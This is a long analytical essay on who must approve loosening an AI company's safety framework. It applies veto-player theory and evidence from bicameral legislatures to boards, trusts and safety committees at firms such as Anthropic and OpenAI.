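# When Several Approvals Amount to One Veto: Boards, Trusts and Safety Committees in AI Companies

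## Safety policies that need several approvals to loosen

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Typical risks are help with building biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Most frameworks name levels of capability and require the developer to act when a model reaches one, by protecting it better against theft, restricting its release, or sometimes halting development. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

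Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law now requires part of the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take on similar duties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly treats frameworks as a means of outside accountability. The rules on internal governance are less demanding. Developers under the California law must describe their internal governance practices, and signatories of the Code must assign oversight to a board or similar body, but companies largely decide for themselves whose consent an amendment needs.

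AI companies often amend their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years, and the fifth of 2026. Many revisions add detail or new safeguards. Others are a loosening, which here means a change to a safety framework, or a decision under it, that permits more risk than before, whether or not it is justified. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

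Tightening is easier than loosening. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A developer can pause releases without amending its safety framework, because the framework only sets a minimum.

### Who decides on a change

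Management normally drafts the framework and proposes amendments, but the arrangements differ after that. The table shows six of them, based on Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and, for the other three companies, passages that METR collected in December 2025.

| Developer | Who proposes or decides | Who advises, reviews or oversees |
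|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, by consultation |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; a board committee oversees |
| Google | No one named | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |
| Microsoft | No one named | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before adoption |
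| G42 | A group of four company officers proposes; the Executive Leadership Committee approves | Outside reviewers, once a year |
| Magic | The board approves changes to its capability thresholds | Outside security and AI safety advisers |

None of these texts clearly requires two bodies outside management to agree before the framework changes. Anthropic does, however, require two such approvals for some decisions made under its framework. It publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, usually approve these reports. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models impose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve.

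Rules that require several approvals to loosen a safety policy are meant for the situation Sharma (2026) describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. A company has promised customers a new model and reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. They all supported the safety policy when it required no sacrifice. Now somebody has to insist on a delay over the CEO's objection. If the CEO can also rewrite the policy, the delay probably won't happen. Requiring a second party's consent means the CEO must also convince someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

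The arrangement also matters to outsiders such as regulators and customers, who can't rely much on a promise that a company can cancel alone. Requiring someone else's approval makes the promise harder to cancel.

The drawback of a veto is that it blocks good amendments along with bad ones. Developers are still learning how to measure dangerous capabilities, and some of the thresholds they set will turn out to be wrong. A body that can block changes that loosen a policy can usually block corrections to it too. So requiring an extra approval is worthwhile only if it stops some bad changes that would otherwise go through, which depends on who gives the approval.

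### The board, the trust and the safety committee

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the CEO, who often has a seat on the board as well. Management acts on the board's authority, so the board can refuse nearly anything that reaches it in time, but much does not reach it. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for deferring to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

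A trust or foundation chooses some or all of the directors in place of the shareholders, so that the choice belongs to people who answer for a mission rather than a return on capital. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints every director of the commercial company. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees can then fill vacancies themselves, as they did in July 2026 when the trust appointed the economist Ben Bernanke as a trustee. Anthropic (2026) said in announcing the appointment that trustees hold no equity in the company. The main power of such a trust is to appoint directors, and it can refuse a particular decision only where a charter, contract or policy gives it that right.

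A "safety committee" is often a committee of the board, made up of a few directors whom the other directors pick to look at safety more closely. Anthropic's had two members in October 2026, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The name can also describe a group of employees, which usually advises the people who appointed it and leaves the decision to them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one example. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* recounts that the CEO appointed its members for year-long terms under the first version of the company's framework.

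A body's seniority is a poor guide to its power here. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that a launch review forum inside Google DeepMind approves the release of models. It describes a more senior council, which includes directors of the parent company Alphabet, as complementing the launch forums, but mentions no approval power for the council.

### Being consulted, appointing and refusing

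The rights of these bodies differ more than their titles do, and company documents often describe those rights with vague verbs such as "oversee", "review" and "consult".

If a body has a right to be consulted, the decision-makers must hear its views before they decide. Its members may persuade them, or embarrass them later by resigning publicly, but the decision-makers can still overrule it. A body that only receives notice has even less influence, because it may learn of the decision too late to discuss it.

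The right to appoint directors is broader but takes effect more slowly. A trust that dislikes what the directors approved can replace them if it learns of the decision, agrees on a response and finds suitable people. The decision stands in the meantime, and if it was to release a model, replacing the directors can't undo any harm the model has already done. Directors who know that the trust can remove them may act on what they expect it to want. That influence is real but hard to observe, and it depends on the trust being willing to act. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within four days, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

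Only a right to refuse stops the particular decision, and only this right is a veto.

Whether Anthropic's trust has a veto depends on the decision. The trust receives ordinary Risk Reports after management has approved them, and the company consults it on changes to the policy. But the trust must approve the choice of outside experts to review a Risk Report, as well as any report that relies on comparison with competitors.

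A body that does nothing blocks a decision that needs its approval, but lets through one that it merely has the power to halt. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, has a power to halt. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, but it has to notice the problem in time. The committee's power is less clear under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company keeps for its legal duties. Under that framework, management presents material updates to the committee "for oversight", which does not settle whether the committee could send one back.

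### Three signatures, one opinion

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor that must agree before the status quo can change. He had presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties in mind, but the definition applies unchanged to companies. A collective actor agrees by majority vote, so a board of seven directors is a single veto player. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if no one approves a change. For an amendment to a safety framework, that is the current text. For a decision to release a model, it is usually that the model stays unreleased.

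The definition also covers people who never sign an approval. If only the CEO and one senior employee, acting together, may propose an amendment, either can block it by refusing to propose it.

Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences become less similar, or less "congruent" in his terms. Company documents show how many approvals a change needs but contain little information about how congruent the approvers are, so the number alone can be a very misleading guide to how hard a policy is to change.

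Suppose a small sports club requires three signatures besides the treasurer's on every cheque, and the signatories are the treasurer's wife, brother and cousin. The treasurer writes a cheque to a friend's building firm for a new clubhouse roof, at twice the going price. The brother signs because he likes the friend and trusts the treasurer. The wife and the cousin also like the friend and heard the same explanation at the same dinner, so they sign too. If the brother had strongly objected to a cheque, the other two would have refused as well. All three are honest and read each cheque before signing it, but because they always reach the same decision, their three signatures protect the club no more than one would.

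Suppose the members replace the cousin with a parent they choose, who has asked another roofer for a price. The cheque still carries three countersignatures. The wife and the brother still make the same decision, but the parent can disagree with them, so the club has a second opinion on the roof.

Separate approving bodies in a company can tend towards the same decisions. A trust that elects directors will look for people whose judgement it shares, since that is why it was given the power to elect them. The better it does this, the less reason there is to expect it to refuse something its directors have accepted. Two bodies that want different things may also give the same answer because the same executives briefed them both. The value of requiring several approvals therefore depends on how many of the bodies could decide differently from the others.

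Answering it takes five steps:

1. **Count the vetoes.** List everyone whose agreement a particular loosening needs, and cross out those whom the company merely consults or informs. Then cross out any body that would never refuse what the remaining ones accept, which happens when its preferences lie between theirs. Legislatures with two chambers offer a check on this rule, because their votes are on record.
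2. **Find the sources of likeness.** Ask who appoints, renews and removes the members of each body, who sits on more than one of them, who gains money from a release, and who writes the briefing papers.
3. **Estimate the protection.** Of the bad loosenings that the other bodies would let through, what share would the extra body stop?
4. **Apply the method to real companies.** Anthropic and OpenAI have the most elaborate arrangements and have published a good deal about them.
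5. **Choose better selection rules.** If two bodies turn out to be one veto, a third signature from the same appointer will not help much. A different appointer might, as long as the members still differ some years later.

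## Counting the vetoes: when an extra approving body changes nothing

An analyst has to know what each body wants before crossing out those that would never refuse what the others accept. Tsebelis draws policies as points on a line or a map, puts each veto player at the policy it likes best, and works out which changes they would all agree to. He began with the 1995 article and developed this geometric method into a general theory of political institutions in *Veto Players* (2002).

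### What each body would accept

The strictness of a safety framework can be placed on a scale from 0, where it permits every release, to 100, where it permits none. In this example, the current framework, the status quo, is at 80. Each body has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and it likes other policies less the further they are from that point in either direction.

A board with an ideal point of 55 finds the status quo of 80 too strict by 25 points, so it prefers any policy less than 25 points from 55, which is any policy between 30 and 80. In general, a body with an ideal point x below 80 accepts any policy between 2x − 80 and 80. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, calls this interval the body's preferred-to set. The winset of the status quo is the overlap of these intervals, so it contains the policies that every veto player prefers to the status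 quo.

Suppose that an amendment needs the consent of four bodies. They all think the current framework is too strict, though by different amounts.

| Body | Ideal point | Policies it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 35 | 0 to 80 |
| Board | 55 | 30 to 80 |
| Trust | 58 | 36 to 80 |
| Safety committee | 60 | 40 to 80 |

Management writes the proposal and the others can only accept or refuse it, so management will choose the policy it likes best among those they would accept. If only the board has to approve, management proposes its own ideal point, 35. The board would rather have 55, but it agrees because 35 is 20 points away from that and the status quo is 25 points away. If the trust must approve too, 35 is slightly too lax for it, so management proposes something just above 36. Adding the committee raises the result to just above 40.

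Requiring two extra approvals has reduced the fall from 45 points to 40. If we remove the board and the trust and keep only the committee, the result is still just above 40, because they would accept any loosening that the committee accepts. Four bodies have to consent, but the outcome depends only on management and the committee.

### The absorption rule

In Tsebelis's terms, management and the committee have absorbed the other two. Absorption depends on the unanimity core, the set of policies from which no move would please every veto player. For management and the committee, the core runs from 35 to 60. If the framework stood at 50, it would stay there, because management would want it looser and the committee would want it stricter. Adding a veto player whose ideal point lies inside the core of the others does not change the core.

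The rule in *Decision Making in Political Systems* was originally narrower, counting two chambers as one only if they had the same political composition. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives the general version, in which a player between two others is a "mute" veto player however many seats or supporters it has.

The proof is short for policies on a single line. Let the body in question have the ideal point b, and let two other veto players have the ideal points a and c, where a ≤ b ≤ c. Suppose someone proposes to loosen the policy from s to a lower point x. A body prefers x to s if its ideal point is below their midpoint, (x + s)/2, because it is then closer to x. If the players at a and c both prefer x, then c is below the midpoint. Since b is no higher than c, the body at b also accepts. Similarly, if the players at a and c both prefer a proposal to tighten,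 then a is above the midpoint, and so is b, which is no lower than a. In the example, a proposal of 42 puts the midpoint at 61. The committee's ideal point, 60, is just below it, so those of the board and the trust must be too.

When veto players' preferences fall on a single line, therefore, at most two of them matter, the most permissive and the strictest. If a company collected ten signatures, the eight in between could change the result only by catching mistakes, which is a separate question from what the signatories want.

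Safety frameworks cover more than one issue, so we can add a second scale for how much the company publishes about its tests. Each body's ideal point is now a position on a map. A body accepts the policies inside a circle that is centred on its ideal point and passes through the status quo. The winset is the area where all the circles overlap. For three veto players, the unanimity core is the triangle with their ideal points as its corners.

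Suppose three players all prefer a new policy to the status quo. If we connect the two policies with a line and draw a second line at right angles through its midpoint, all three players must be on the new policy's side of the second line. The triangle between them is then on that side too, so any fourth player inside it also prefers the new policy. Tsebelis uses this argument to show that the rule holds for any number of issues.

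But with two issues, a body has more ways to fall outside the core. In one example, the status quo is 80 for strictness and 50 for publication. Management's ideal point is 35 and 30, the committee's is 60 and 30, and the trust's is 58 and 70. Management proposes to lower strictness to 45 and publication to 30. The committee accepts because the proposal is 15 points from its ideal and the status quo is 28. The trust refuses because the proposal is 42 points from its ideal and the status quo is only 30. It would have accepted the same cut in strictness if publication had stayed at 50. Management and the committee therefore absorb the trust when an amendment changes only strictness, but not when it combines the two issues.

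### Stricter outliers and more permissive ones

An approving body can differ from the others and still offer no protection. James Madison, in a passage that Tsebelis quotes, argued that two chambers guard against bad combinations "in proportion to the dissimilarity of the two bodies", but for a safety policy, the direction in which the bodies differ matters as much as how far they differ.

On the single scale of strictness used earlier, a fifth body with an ideal point of 78 would accept only policies between 76 and 80, so strictness would fall only to 76. A body at 85 would find even the current framework too lax and would block every loosening.

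Suppose instead that the fifth body represents investors and has an ideal point of 20. It disagrees with the committee more than anyone else does, but it would accept any loosening, down to 0. Management still gets just above 40, so requiring the investors' approval adds no protection.

An analyst who measured only the distance between the most permissive body and the strictest would miss this. That distance is 25 points without a fifth body, and 40 with either the investor body or a body at 75. But a body at 75 would stop the fall at 70, while with the investor body it still stops at 40.

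The investor body can still do harm when the policy is already lax, because it lies outside the core of the other four and they do not absorb its veto. If the framework stood at 25, management would propose 35, and the board, the trust and the committee would accept. The investors would refuse, and the framework would stay at 25. Management could still behave more carefully than the framework requires, but it could not write the stricter standard into the framework.

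On this scale, an extra body adds protection against loosening only if it is stricter than the strictest existing body.

A body that blocks every loosening, as the one at 85 does, gives everyone else a reason to get rid of it. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that more restrictive national veto institutions, such as upper houses, were more likely to lose powers or disappear, unless their composition stayed close to that of the bodies they were checking.

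### Counting in practice

Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps. He first lists the institutions whose agreement the rules require. If the same groups within an institution always form its majority, he replaces the institution with those groups. He then removes any player that the others absorb.

A body that can only delay a decision does not belong on the list. The upper houses of Britain and Austria can delay a law, but the lower house can overrule them, so *Decision Making in Political Systems* treats both countries as having one chamber.

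The second step can increase the number of veto players. Suppose a board has seven members, three chosen by the founders, three by a trust and one by the investors. If any four directors can pass an amendment, the board is a single veto player. But if in practice nothing passes unless both the founders' directors and the trust's directors support it, each group has a veto and the board counts as two players. Their positions may be further apart than those of the board and an outside committee would be.

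The list of veto players depends on the decision. In Germany, only some laws need the consent of the upper house, so there are one or two institutional veto players depending on the subject. Similarly, only some decisions at Anthropic need the consent of its trust. An analyst has to repeat the count for each kind of decision, and may find that a body which others absorb on one kind is decisive on another.

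It also matters whether a body can be bypassed. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing French government, the government passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter on amending constitutions, Tsebelis derives two rules from such cases. Adding a required consent never makes a policy easier to change, though it may make no difference, and adding an alternative procedure never makes it harder. If management can get the effect of an amendment by reinterpreting a threshold, and reinterpretation needs fewer signatures, then the number of signatures an amendment needs overstates the protection.

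### Boards and committees that vote

So far each body has had one ideal point, as if it were a person, but real boards vote and their members disagree. This causes little trouble on a single scale. Miller relies on the classic result that the member in the middle decides under majority rule, because any proposal that wins this member's support also wins the support of everyone on one side of them. A board whose seven members have ideal points of 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70 and 78 votes as if it were one person at 55.

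With two or more issues, there is usually no such member. One majority of directors can prefer policy A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so the board has no consistent ranking. If three directors vote by majority and their ideal points don't lie on a straight line, then for every policy there is another that a majority prefers.

Tsebelis's solution is an approximation. Every group of voters has a central circle, called the yolk, which is usually small. If the yolk has radius r and the status quo is a distance d from its centre, every policy that a majority prefers to the status quo lies within d + 2r of the centre. The board therefore behaves much like a single person whose preferred policy is at the centre, but it may accept somewhat more changes. If d is 25 and r is 2, for example, a majority may accept policies up to 29 points from the centre, while the single person would accept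 none beyond 25. The difference matters most for small changes. A board may approve a minor loosening that the single person would have refused, because a different majority can form around each proposal.

The majority a board requires is also important. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis considers a legislature of seven. If five votes are necessary for a change, no policy between the third and fifth members' ideal points can move. If six are necessary, the frozen stretch runs from the second member to the sixth. The same reasoning, applied to the board of seven with a status quo of 80, gives these results:

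| Votes required to loosen | Ideal point of the deciding director | Lowest policy the board would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 55 | 30 |
| 5 of 7 | 60 | 40 |
| 6 of 7 | 70 | 60 |
| 7 of 7 | 78 | 76 |

Requiring five votes instead of four protects the framework exactly as much as adding the safety committee did. Requiring six protects it far more than the board, the trust and the committee do together when the board decides by simple majority. A company that wants a real second opinion may already have it in the minority on its board, and a higher threshold would give that minority a veto. The higher threshold helps only if such a minority exists. If all seven directors stood at 55, even a unanimity rule would let the policy fall to 30.

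Absences can change the threshold without anyone intending it. Tsebelis observes that a rule requiring a majority of all members becomes stricter when some are absent. If a third are absent, three quarters of those present must agree. Suppose the directors at 35 and 45 step aside because they own shares. If the rules still require four votes, four of the remaining five directors must agree. The director at 70 then decides, and the lowest acceptable policy rises from 30 to 60. If the rules require only a majority of those voting, three votes suffice, the director at 60 decides, and the policy can fall to 40.

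### Who writes the proposal

In the original example, the committee's ideal was 60, but management got 40 because it was the agenda setter, the player who chooses the proposal that the others can only accept or refuse.

If the committee wrote the proposal instead, it would choose 60, and the other three bodies would accept because they all prefer 60 to 80. Giving the committee a veto raised the outcome by about 4 points, from 36 to 40, and letting it write the proposal would add another 20. Tsebelis points out that agenda control matters less when few changes are acceptable. If one veto player is at 78, management can get 76 by writing the proposal, while that body can get 78 by writing it instead.

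An agenda setter can also exploit a status quo that everyone dislikes. Suppose the framework stood at 90 instead of 80. The committee would then accept anything above 30 to replace it, and management could have its ideal of 35. The stricter starting point produces a laxer result because refusing would leave the committee with a framework it likes even less. So a very strict framework that nobody on the approving bodies believes in may be less safe than a moderately strict one that they support.

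The committee can resist by committing itself in advance. Miller includes a version of the game in which the player with the veto first announces which proposals it will refuse. If the committee announces that it will refuse anything below 60, and management believes it, management's best choice is to propose 60. But management may not believe it, because the committee would still be better off accepting a final offer of 45 than keeping 80. Written criteria that the committee would be embarrassed to abandon might make the announcement more believable.

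### How well anyone can know the preferences

All these results depend on what each body prefers, and companies do not publish their trustees' ideal points. Ganghof (2003) argues in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that identifying preferences is the weak point of the whole approach. He accepts that people with a veto will use it to protect their interests, but objects that researchers often assume what those interests are or measure them badly, and that with enough freedom they can make almost any outcome fit the theory.

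The danger is circular reasoning. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour, often the same behaviour they want to explain. If a trust approves a loosening, a researcher could conclude that it was permissive and then explain the approval by its permissiveness. Researchers can also adjust the list of players. Ganghof cites work on pension reform by the political scientist Giuliano Bonoli, who found that a powerful British government had made concessions to its opponents. Bonoli then divided the government into several players, and the veto explanation still worked.

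Ganghof is equally critical of Tsebelis's own test, which compared the number of important labour laws that European governments passed. The most divided coalitions passed about one law fewer than single-party governments. The result depended heavily on four exceptional governments, and the parties' positions came from rough expert ratings that never changed. Ganghof suggests that if the test had failed, people would have blamed the ratings and kept the theory, so its success is only weak evidence for the theory. He would call the theory a coherent framework that needs further assumptions before anyone can test it.

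Some of his objections affect the absorption rule directly. One is that preferences over policies depend partly on beliefs about what the policies will do. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand cut theirs about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did in Britain. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about the effects of high rates. Similarly, after a rival's launch, an AI company's board, trust and committee could all decide at once that the current framework is too strict. They may then agree when the decision comes, even if they disagreed widely a year earlier.

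It is also possible to overlook a real veto. Tsebelis expects politicians to appoint judges who share their views, so that courts add no veto. Ganghof replies that judges may share the politicians' aims and still want different policies, because they work under different constraints. German parties and judges both support taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties weigh that principle against budgets and elections, while the Constitutional Court considers what is legally defensible. The court became a crucial veto player on tax. Similarly, a trust might choose directors who share its concern for safety and still end up stricter than they are, because only the directors have to worry about revenue.

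Tsebelis also assumes that a body accepts any improvement on the status quo, however small. Ganghof relaxes this assumption with what he calls a sacrifice ratio. This is the furthest a new policy can be from a player's ideal point before the player refuses it, divided by the status quo's distance from that point. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is always 1, but an opposition party may have a lower one because it loses votes by helping the government succeed.

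Trustees who expect to share the blame if a loosening goes wrong could behave like that opposition party. In the example, the status quo is 22 points from the trust's ideal of 58. With a ratio of 0.5, the trust tolerates a distance of only 11 and refuses anything below 47. Management must then offer 47 instead of 40, even though the trust's ideal point lies between management's and the committee's. A ratio above 1 has the opposite effect. If the committee's members have a ratio of 1.2 because they want to keep their seats, they will accept a policy as low as 36, which is further from their ideal than the status quo.

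These objections are serious, but they apply equally to the simpler practice of counting signatures. Anyone who claims that a third signature makes a framework safer is also making an assumption about preferences, which the absorption rule makes explicit, that the third body would refuse something the other two accept.

The rule also needs less information than it seems to. In the example, the board's position could be anywhere from 0 to 60 without changing the result, as long as the committee has a veto. The committee is the strictest body, and an error of one point in its ideal point moves the predicted outcome by two. It is therefore most useful to find out which body is strictest and how strict it is.

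The analyst can avoid circularity by estimating the positions before the decision, using other evidence such as who appointed the members, what they stand to gain and what they have said in public. The estimate may be rough, but the analyst can then test it against the decision.

The wider theory has gained support since Ganghof wrote. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) scored 94 democracies on how hard their rules make it to amend the constitution. Countries with rigid rules adopted fewer significant amendments, while those with flexible rules sometimes adopted many and sometimes few, as expected if flexibility permits change without causing it. But he based the scores on the written rules alone, so the results show that required consents matter in general but do not test absorption. Testing absorption requires recorded votes by bodies whose preferences are sometimes alike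 and sometimes not, which two-chamber legislatures provide.

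## What two-chamber legislatures show about bodies that think alike

About two in five countries have a legislature with two chambers. Voters usually elect the lower house, while the second chamber often represents regions or consists of appointed members. Where both must pass a bill, each has a veto, like a board and a trust that must both approve a loosening. Members' parties and votes are public, so researchers can compare periods when the chambers wanted the same things with periods when they did not, while the rules stayed nearly the same.

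### Equal power and different members

The political scientist Arend Lijphart considered a second chamber strong only if it had roughly the same powers as the lower house and a different membership. He called the first condition "symmetry" and the second "incongruence".

His answers covered more than these labels suggest. *A new index of bicameralism* (Mueller, Vatter and Dick, 2021) points out that he considered direct election when judging power, because he thought unelected chambers lacked the legitimacy to use their power. When judging membership, he considered whether small regions had extra seats, whether the electoral rules differed and sometimes how much parties mattered.

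Tsebelis and Jeannette Money, who wrote a 1997 book on two-chamber legislatures, used a narrower test. *Bicameralism and government formation* (Giannetti, Pedrazzani and Pinto, 2020) reports that they treated two chambers as potentially separate veto players only if the parties' representation in them differed. Where members reliably vote with their party, this test reflects their preferences more closely than one based on the district or region they represent.

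The two approaches can give different results for Germany. Its second chamber, the Bundesrat, consists of delegates from the state governments, so its membership always differs from that of the elected lower house, the Bundestag. But its party majority depends on who governs the states. When the same parties control both chambers, the Bundesrat still counts as a strong second chamber under Lijphart's approach, but under the party test it adds little or no veto.

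Italy's two chambers could disagree even though their memberships looked similar. Voters elected nearly all members of both, and Senate seats were distributed by population. But a 2005 electoral law gave the winners bonus seats nationally in the lower house and region by region in the Senate, so the same parties could win one chamber and lose the other.

Even party shares can mislead, because a veto depends on who can win a vote in each chamber. Giannetti and colleagues score the difference between two chambers from 0 to 100 by adding up the differences between each party's seat shares and halving the total. If one party has 51% of the lower house and 49% of the second chamber, and its only rival has the rest, the score is just 2, but the chambers have opposite majorities. If the party's shares are 90% and 60%, the score is 30, but it wins every vote in both. Similarly, two company boards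 with nearly all the same members could decide differently, and two with no members in common could always agree.

### Germany with similar and different majorities

König (2001), in *Bicameralism and Party Politics in Germany*, studied labour policy in the 1980s, when Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition parties controlled both chambers. Researchers had asked 126 organisations, including the parliamentary parties and state governments, for their views on 32 proposals. König used the answers to place the parties and states on two scales, one for labour regulation and one for social spending. He then estimated the centre of each chamber and calculated the compromise they would reach.

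He did this under three assumptions. If all parties and states could form any majority, the centres were some distance apart and the predicted compromise stayed close to existing policy. If only the governing side counted in each chamber, the centres nearly coincided, and the model predicted less regulation and lower social spending. The result was the same whether the Bundesrat had a full veto or a weaker right to object. The policies that passed moved in the predicted direction.

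The opposition did not control the Bundesrat in the period König studied, so he simulated different majorities by giving each state on the opposition side one extra vote there. The Bundesrat's centre moved almost directly opposite the Bundestag's, with current policy between them, so hardly any change was acceptable to both. His evidence on similar majorities is stronger and supports the absorption rule. Some states held more extreme views on social policy than any party in the Bundestag, but the chambers still behaved much like one because the same side had a majority in both.

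*Legislative Self-Restraint Under Divided Government in Germany, 1976–2002* (Manow and Burkhart, 2007) reports actual votes under both conditions. Manow and Burkhart collected 5,038 bills and analysed the 1,935 relevant ones, leaving out treaties, constitutional amendments and bills that never passed the Bundestag. Slightly more than half of the analysed bills needed the Bundesrat's consent. The Bundesrat could object to the rest, but the Bundestag could overrule it. These bills serve as a control group because it should matter much less for them which parties hold the Bundesrat.

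The table shows how often the main opposition party still voted against a bill in the Bundestag's final vote.

| Power of the Bundesrat over the bill | Government controls the Bundesrat | Neither side clearly controls it | Opposition controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can veto | 31% | 20% | 12% |
| Can only object | 24% | 30% | 29% |

When the opposition gained a real veto, it opposed far fewer of the bills subject to that veto. Its opposition to other bills did not fall, so a generally friendlier political mood can't explain the change. The government made some concessions before bills left the Bundestag and others in a committee that negotiates between the chambers. The pattern remained after Manow and Burkhart controlled for the policy area, the parliamentary term and whether the bill merely carried out European rules.

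Fewer than 3% of the bills that needed the Bundesrat's consent failed because of a veto. Governments were negotiating with the opposition to avoid vetoes, so a researcher who counted only vetoes would have wrongly concluded that the Bundesrat hardly mattered.

This makes it hard to interpret a company trust that has never refused anything. It may always agree with the board, or management may know what it would refuse and avoid proposing it. The German votes separate these possibilities because they show what happened to similar bills when control of the veto changed. But they do not show how much the government conceded. An opposition party might support a bill after a small amendment, and the government might quietly drop its most controversial plans.

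*Veto power fosters cooperative behaviour* (Hohendorf, Saalfeld and Sieberer, 2021) examined all recorded roll-call votes in the Bundestag from 1949 to 2013. Government and opposition were more likely to vote together on laws that needed the Bundesrat's consent when the opposition had a majority there. This held after accounting for how far apart the parties' election manifestos were. The exceptions include the last years of the Kohl government, when the Social Democrats used the Bundesrat to make the government look incapable of acting, according to a University of Bamberg summary, *New article in West European Politics*. People with a veto may use it to damage an opponent as well as to improve a policy.

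### Italy's powerful but redundant Senate

Italy's Senate has the same powers as the lower house. Both must pass an identical text before it becomes law, and a government needs the confidence of both. But *Compromesso astorico* (Tsebelis, 2017) explains that for much of the period after 1947 the Senate did not restrict what could pass, because its party composition matched that of the lower house.

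Italian policy was nevertheless slow to change. Tsebelis attributes this to coalitions of many parties and to the Christian Democrats' permanent place in government. Someone who looked only at the constitution would have concluded that the Senate was blocking changes, when the coalition parties were. Similarly, if a company's safety framework stays strict for years, the reason may be a cautious CEO rather than the trust that must approve amendments.

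After the electoral law of 2005, Italy's two chambers could differ more, and governments found their equal powers harder to work with. In October 2015 the Senate voted 179 to 10 for a reform that would remove its veto over most laws but keep it for constitutional amendments. Regional councils would choose future senators. More than a hundred senators boycotted the vote.

Tsebelis predicted that the reform would make ordinary laws easier to change and the constitution harder to change. The rule for amending the constitution would stay the same, but one of the chambers that had to consent would have a different kind of member. A company could likewise make its safety framework harder to loosen by changing who gives an existing approval, without adding a new one.

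Tsebelis also expected the Constitutional Court to gain power over the meaning of the constitution, because parliament would find it harder to overturn a ruling by amendment. He cites a study by Santoni and Zucchini, which found that the court rejected more laws on constitutional grounds when the parties needed for an amendment were further apart. Other researchers disputed this, but he replies that they counted all kinds of court decisions and measured coalition size rather than the distance between parties. If the finding is right, a framework that is hard to amend gives more influence to whoever interprets its terms.

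Italian voters rejected the reform in December 2016, so the prediction was never tested.

### How the choice of members changes the result

Regrouping the same voters can have a large effect. In *The Bicameral Legislature*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) begin with nine people, three from each of the labour, property and trade interests. Each interest elects one member of the House. For the Senate, the nine form three districts, each with one person from every interest. Both chambers decide by majority vote.

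Suppose the House members for labour and property support a law that benefits their voters at the expense of trade. They need two senators to pass it. If two senators were each elected by labour and property voters, they will support the law, and the result is the same as with one chamber. But if one of them depends on a trade voter, the law fails. Only a law that benefits all three interests can then pass, which is close to a rule of unanimity. The two cases have the same voters, districts and voting rules, and differ only in the alliances that elected the senators.

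Buchanan and Tullock also estimate the effect for a larger group of 39,601 voters, arranged in a square of 199 columns and 199 rows. Each column elects a member of one chamber, and each row elects a member of the other. To pass a bill, a chamber needs the votes of 100 of its 199 members, each backed by at least 100 of the 199 voters in their column or row. So 10,000 voters can control one chamber.

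Passing a bill through both chambers also takes 10,000 supporters in each. If the overlap is random, about a quarter of these, or 2,500 voters, count in both chambers, so the bill needs roughly 17,500 different supporters. With one chamber, a bill would need that much support only if passing it required a seven-eighths majority. If both chambers used the same districts, 10,000 voters would again be enough.

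They acknowledge that no real legislature mixes its voters so thoroughly. But they argue that a well-chosen second chamber obstructs deals among small groups that care intensely about a measure, while hardly obstructing a measure that most voters support when everyone cares about it equally. Requiring a very large majority in a single chamber obstructs both. For a safety framework, the ideal extra body would similarly stop changes that loosen it to benefit a few insiders and allow sensible corrections, though we can't tell from the model whether a particular trust would do so.

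### Capture and loss of power

Politicians who face an independent veto can either gain control of the body that holds it or take the veto away. Ganghof and Eppner looked for both responses in 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015.

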